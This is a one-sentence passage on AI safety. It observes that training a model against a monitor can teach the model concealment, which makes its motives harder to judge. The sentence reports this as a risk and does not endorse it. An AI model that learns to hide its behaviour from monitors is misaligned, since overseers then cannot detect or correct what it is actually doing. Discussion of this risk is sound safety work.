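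Some safeguards can also make a model's motives harder to judge, since training against a monitor can teach concealment.
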